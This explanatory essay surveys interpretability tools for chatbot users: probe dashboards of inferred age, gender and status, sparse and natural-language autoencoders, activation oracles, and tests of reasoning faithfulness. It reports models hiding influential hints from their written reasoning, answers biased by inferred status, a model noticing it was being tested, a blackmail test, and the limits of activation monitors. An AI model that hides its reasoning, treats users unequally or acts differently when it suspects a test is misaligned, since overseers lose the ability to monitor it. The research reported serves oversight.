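A chatbot's user is both an operator and an affected person, because she acts on the chatbot's answers and the model may adapt those answers to the kind of person it infers she is. An attribution over the words of her message could easily miss this inference, which may draw on the whole conversation. Researchers can instead look for the inference in the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and show her what they find.

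### A dashboard of the chatbot's assumptions

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype of such a display, which covers the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A panel beside the chat shows the model's current estimate of each attribute as a percentage, and the user can change it. The chatbot ran on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model whose internal activity anyone can inspect.

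The readings come from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's activity. Training them requires conversations with users whose attributes are known. The researchers found no suitable collection, so they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to generate 13,900 conversations in which the user played an assigned role, such as an adolescent or a college graduate. To check the conversations, they had GPT-4 classify the user from the text. Its answers matched the assigned role in 88 per cent of the conversations about age, 93 per cent of those about gender and 95 per cent of those about socioeconomic status. It could not reliably identify the user's level of education unless the user had stated it.

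To each conversation the researchers added an unfinished sentence, "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activity at its last word. This gave them a list *x* of 5,120 numbers. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta\cdot x}}$$

Training sets the weights θ to best separate, for example, adolescents from all other users. If the activity had only two numbers, 2 and −1, and the weights were 1.5 and 0.5, the weighted sum would be 2.5 and the panel would show 92 per cent.

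When the user changes a reading, the program adds a fixed list of numbers to the activity before the model answers. In the toy case, subtracting twice the weights changes the activity to −1 and −2, and the reading falls to 8 per cent. Because the reading is calculated from those two numbers, it would fall even if the model never used them. Only a change in the model's answers can show that the model uses them.

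For each attribute, Chen and colleagues tested this with 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question by pushing the model's internal activity towards opposite readings of the attribute, then asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its reading. Guessing would be right half the time. They compared the probes used to read the attributes with a second set, trained on the activity at the end of the user's message.

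| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading accuracy, first set | **98%** | **94%** | **96%** | **97%** |
| Reading accuracy, second set | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Answers matched, first set | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Answers matched, second set | **100%** | **93%** | **100%** | **97%** |

The probes that read the user's attributes better were worse at changing the model's answers, so the prototype's controls use the second set, which reads the model at the end of the user's message. The difference may be because the unfinished sentence prompts the model to infer something about the user that it doesn't fully use when it answers, while at the end of the user's message it is about to start the answer.

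A user would struggle to notice some of the changes in the answers without the controls. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

### What 19 people did with the dashboard

Chen and colleagues then recruited 19 people, most of them students or researchers, to ask the chatbot for a party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. Each participant did one task with an ordinary chat window, one with the panel added, and one with both the panel and its controls.

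After six turns of conversation, the readings for age, gender and education matched the participants' own accounts 78 per cent of the time, well below the accuracy on invented conversations. Averaged over all turns, the readings were right more often for men (70.4 per cent) than for women (58.6 per cent). The researchers did not ask participants about their socioeconomic status, so they could not check the accuracy of that reading.

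A reading can be wrong about the user and still be faithful to the model. One man's panel showed that the chatbot had classed him as a woman, and the chatbot was suggesting dresses to him. The researchers saw this kind of match several times. The 78 per cent figure therefore measures how accurately the model and the probe together identified users, not how faithfully the panel reflected the model. A panel that gave this man's gender correctly would have scored higher but would not have explained why the chatbot suggested dresses.

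Participants used the controls to run their own counterfactuals, much as Huang and Grote propose for people who want to contest a decision. One man asked for a 10-day trip to the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status to low and got an itinerary for 8 days. Three people got longer or more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Nearly half the participants found a biased response.

These discoveries are the best evidence in the study that the dashboard was useful, because participants saw the answers change and did not have to trust the panel. The cause of the changes is less clear. The method assumes that the model represents each attribute independently, but moving the model's activity towards "low status" might also move it towards "young" or "less educated".

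On a seven-point scale, participants rated their wish to see the panel at 6.11 and to use its controls at 6.00. Five found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's guesses about them, and seven worried about privacy. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the panel described them correctly, which is a poor basis for trust because a model that guesses someone's age correctly can still be wrong about the flights. The study didn't measure whether participants made better decisions and, unlike the fraud experiments, had no control condition with random readings.

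### Splitting activity into labelled features

A probe finds only what someone has decided to look for. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, learns its own list of internal features from the activity. It is a network that must rebuild each list of numbers *h* from a small selection of learned patterns:

$$\min\;\Bigl\|h-\sum_i a_i d_i\Bigr\|^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i$$

Each *d* is a pattern that stays the same for all inputs, and *a*, which cannot be negative, is how active that pattern is for the current input. The last term is a common penalty for using too many patterns at once. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in this training requires the patterns to make sense to a person. Many do, but someone has to name them after training.

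A language model usually labels each feature by reading the passages in which it is most active and describing what they have in common. Researchers then test the label by using it to predict how active the feature will be on other text. A label can pass this test even if it describes something that only accompanies what the feature responds to. Suppose a feature responds to any quantity with a unit, but the passages in which it is most active are all about drug doses, so it is labeled "medication". The label will predict the feature's activity well on medical text, but a user who asks for a cake recipe will also see "medication" because the recipe contains quantities with units.

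A stricter test is to change the feature and see whether the model's answer changes. Šekrst and Geld describe how Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labelled Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers swapped it for a California feature, the model answered "Sacramento". This result supports the label and shows that the model used the feature.

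However, the features in that experiment belonged to a substitute network trained to imitate Claude, so they may not exactly match anything inside Claude. Analyzing a single prompt also took a lot of human work. A chatbot that displayed hundreds of features for every message would have to rely on labels that nobody had tested in this way.

Choosing features by their labels is also a rough way to build a detector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) detected harmful text with individual neurons rather than autoencoder features, choosing the neurons partly by their automatic descriptions. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A designer who already knows which four attributes to show should therefore probably use probes, and keep automatically labelled features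 for finding assumptions nobody thought to look for.

### Translating activity into sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a tool that turns activity into English without a list of features. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives the activity at one point in a text and writes a few short descriptions. The second, the reconstructor, gets only these descriptions and tries to recover the original numbers. Training rewards both copies for an accurate recovery, which the researchers measure as

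$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here *h* is the original activity, *ĥ* is the recovered version, and *h̄* is the average over many texts. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect recovery scores 1. The tools for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This measure does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To discourage that, the researchers asked another Claude model to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at that point in the text, and first trained both copies on its summaries. They then penalised the verbaliser for departing from the style of those summaries. To check for a code, they paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning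 of the words.

But a description can be consistently wrong and still pass these checks. Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows that a description identifies the activity, but not that the description is correct. For example, the tool may report that the model suspects a test when the activity only represents that the prompt looks artificial. If the same activity always gets the same description, the reconstructor can still recover the numbers from it, and translating the description into French will preserve the mistake.

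Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results partly support this argument. Reconstruction improved steadily during training, but the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat. In one case the tool quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", though the prompt contained nothing like it. However, deleting a true claim from a description usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so reconstruction quality does depend to some extent on whether the claims are true.

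The tool was right about broad themes more often than about names and quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring points in the text. The researchers therefore read its output for repeated themes. A chatbot user who clicked on one word and read one description would not see whether a claim recurred. These rules of thumb also come from claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Users would want claims about the model's reasoning, which are harder to check.

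### Checking a translation by other means

Independent evidence sometimes confirms the tool's descriptions. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language well before it replied. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected a fault in the training data, and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers in the original language. Like the dashboard, the tool had exposed an assumption about the user, but one that no designer would have thought to display.

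Editing a description is another way to check it. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, the tool's description at the end of the first line indicated that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activity. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house", but the method worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

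In another experiment, Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number although its instructions rewarded even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activity could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, since the same edit would affect all three. This second reading seems safer. The difference may not matter much to a user who wants to know what would change the answer, but using the word "believes" in a display would overstate what the experiment showed.

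Researchers can also train a model to answer direct questions about another model's activity, such as whether the user seems to be a child. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes general-purpose tools of this kind. A question-and-answer box would suit a chatbot's users better than pages of descriptions, but a question can suggest its own answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar tools, rewording the question shifted the tools' scores by up to about ten percentage points, and the tools sometimes confidently gave detailed but invented reasons. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) finds that the confidence these tools express in words can fail to reflect their internal uncertainty, so users could not safely judge an answer by how confident it sounds.

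### Who sees these readings now

So far the main readers are researchers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that Anthropic used the translation tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work that can produce useful results sooner. One reason is that models may do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect internal activity. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move towards practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

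A monitor can be useful to investigators even when its output is too unreliable to show to users. If it raises a false alarm, an investigator can read the transcript, run other tests and drop the matter, but a user who reads that the chatbot suspects her of lying cannot. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many techniques are poorly understood, even for monitoring.

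The public can try some of the tools on Neuronpedia, a research website that hosts a demonstration of the translation tool for several open models. Chen and colleagues' dashboard was a prototype. None of these projects reports a commercial chatbot that shows ordinary users readings of its internal activity.

Computation is one obstacle. The translation tool writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for every point it reads, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every point in a text longer than about ten thousand tokens. A probe needs only one weighted sum for each reading, so a live panel of a few attributes would take far less computation.

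### The model's own account of its reasoning

Many chatbots already offer an explanation that is easier to produce. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and users can often read some or all of it. The fidelity of this working needs testing like that of any other explanation, even though it may look like a direct record of how the model reached its answer.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews several ways to test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful. One is to cut the reasoning short, paraphrase it or insert a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. If the answer stays the same after a serious error is inserted midway, it probably did not depend on that step. Another is to ask two questions that contradict each other. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) treats using different arguments to defend the same answer to both as a sign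 of unfaithful reasoning.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, also from 2025, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, and an honest account of its reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In most cases, therefore, a reader would have seen arguments for the answer but no mention of the hint.

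Those figures are for models from early 2025. A study cited in *Lie to Me* found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training, but it used only one kind of hint. Newer findings are less encouraging about how much a model's written reasoning reveals. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Neither finding comes from the hint test, so they don't show how often a current model would mention the professor.

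*Lie to Me* also distinguishes how faithful written reasoning is from how well someone can monitor a model by reading it. Every written step may be true while the decisive factor is missing. A lender's letter has the same fault if it gives several true reasons but omits the most important one.

Reading a model's internal activity can reveal some of what its text omits. Claude rarely mentions during coding tests that it might be taking a test, but *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the translation tool found signs that Claude was aware of this on 26 per cent of the problems in one popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations. The signs tended to become less common when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. The percentages are useful for comparing situations, but the researchers warn that they don't measure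 how strongly the model suspects a test.

The tool can also miss what the model has written down. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the tool detected awareness of being tested in fewer transcripts than could be found by reading the model's written reasoning. The researchers had applied it to only 50 points in each long response, but its descriptions didn't mention suspicion even at points right next to an explicit statement of it. A monitor should therefore use both sources, and a user shouldn't assume that a reading of the model's internals overrides what the model wrote.

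### Information that is present but not used

Finding a concept in a model's activity does not show that the concept affected the answer. In one case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. An analysis of its internal features found one for numbers ending in 91 and another for numbers ending in 92. A user shown the active features would have seen both and could not have told which one the model had relied on. The researchers had to estimate each feature's effect on the answer to learn that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and given it more weight than the tool's result.

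A dashboard that shows "female, 90 per cent" beside a soup recipe may be accurate, but the model might have given a man the same recipe. If the user sets the reading to male and gets the same recipe, gender probably made no difference to it. If the recipe changes, that shows the model can respond to the signal, but perhaps only because the control changed the signal more than an ordinary conversation would. A fairer test would remove the signal instead of reversing it, or change it by no more than it varies between real users.

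Information can also affect an answer without appearing on any display. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether a concept is present in a model's activity and whether a question-answering tool can report it, and finds that training can leave such tools with blind spots for particular concepts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed a method that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words, and found much more processing outside them. So if a chatbot company showed users an empty panel, it could not honestly tell them that the model had made no assumptions about them.
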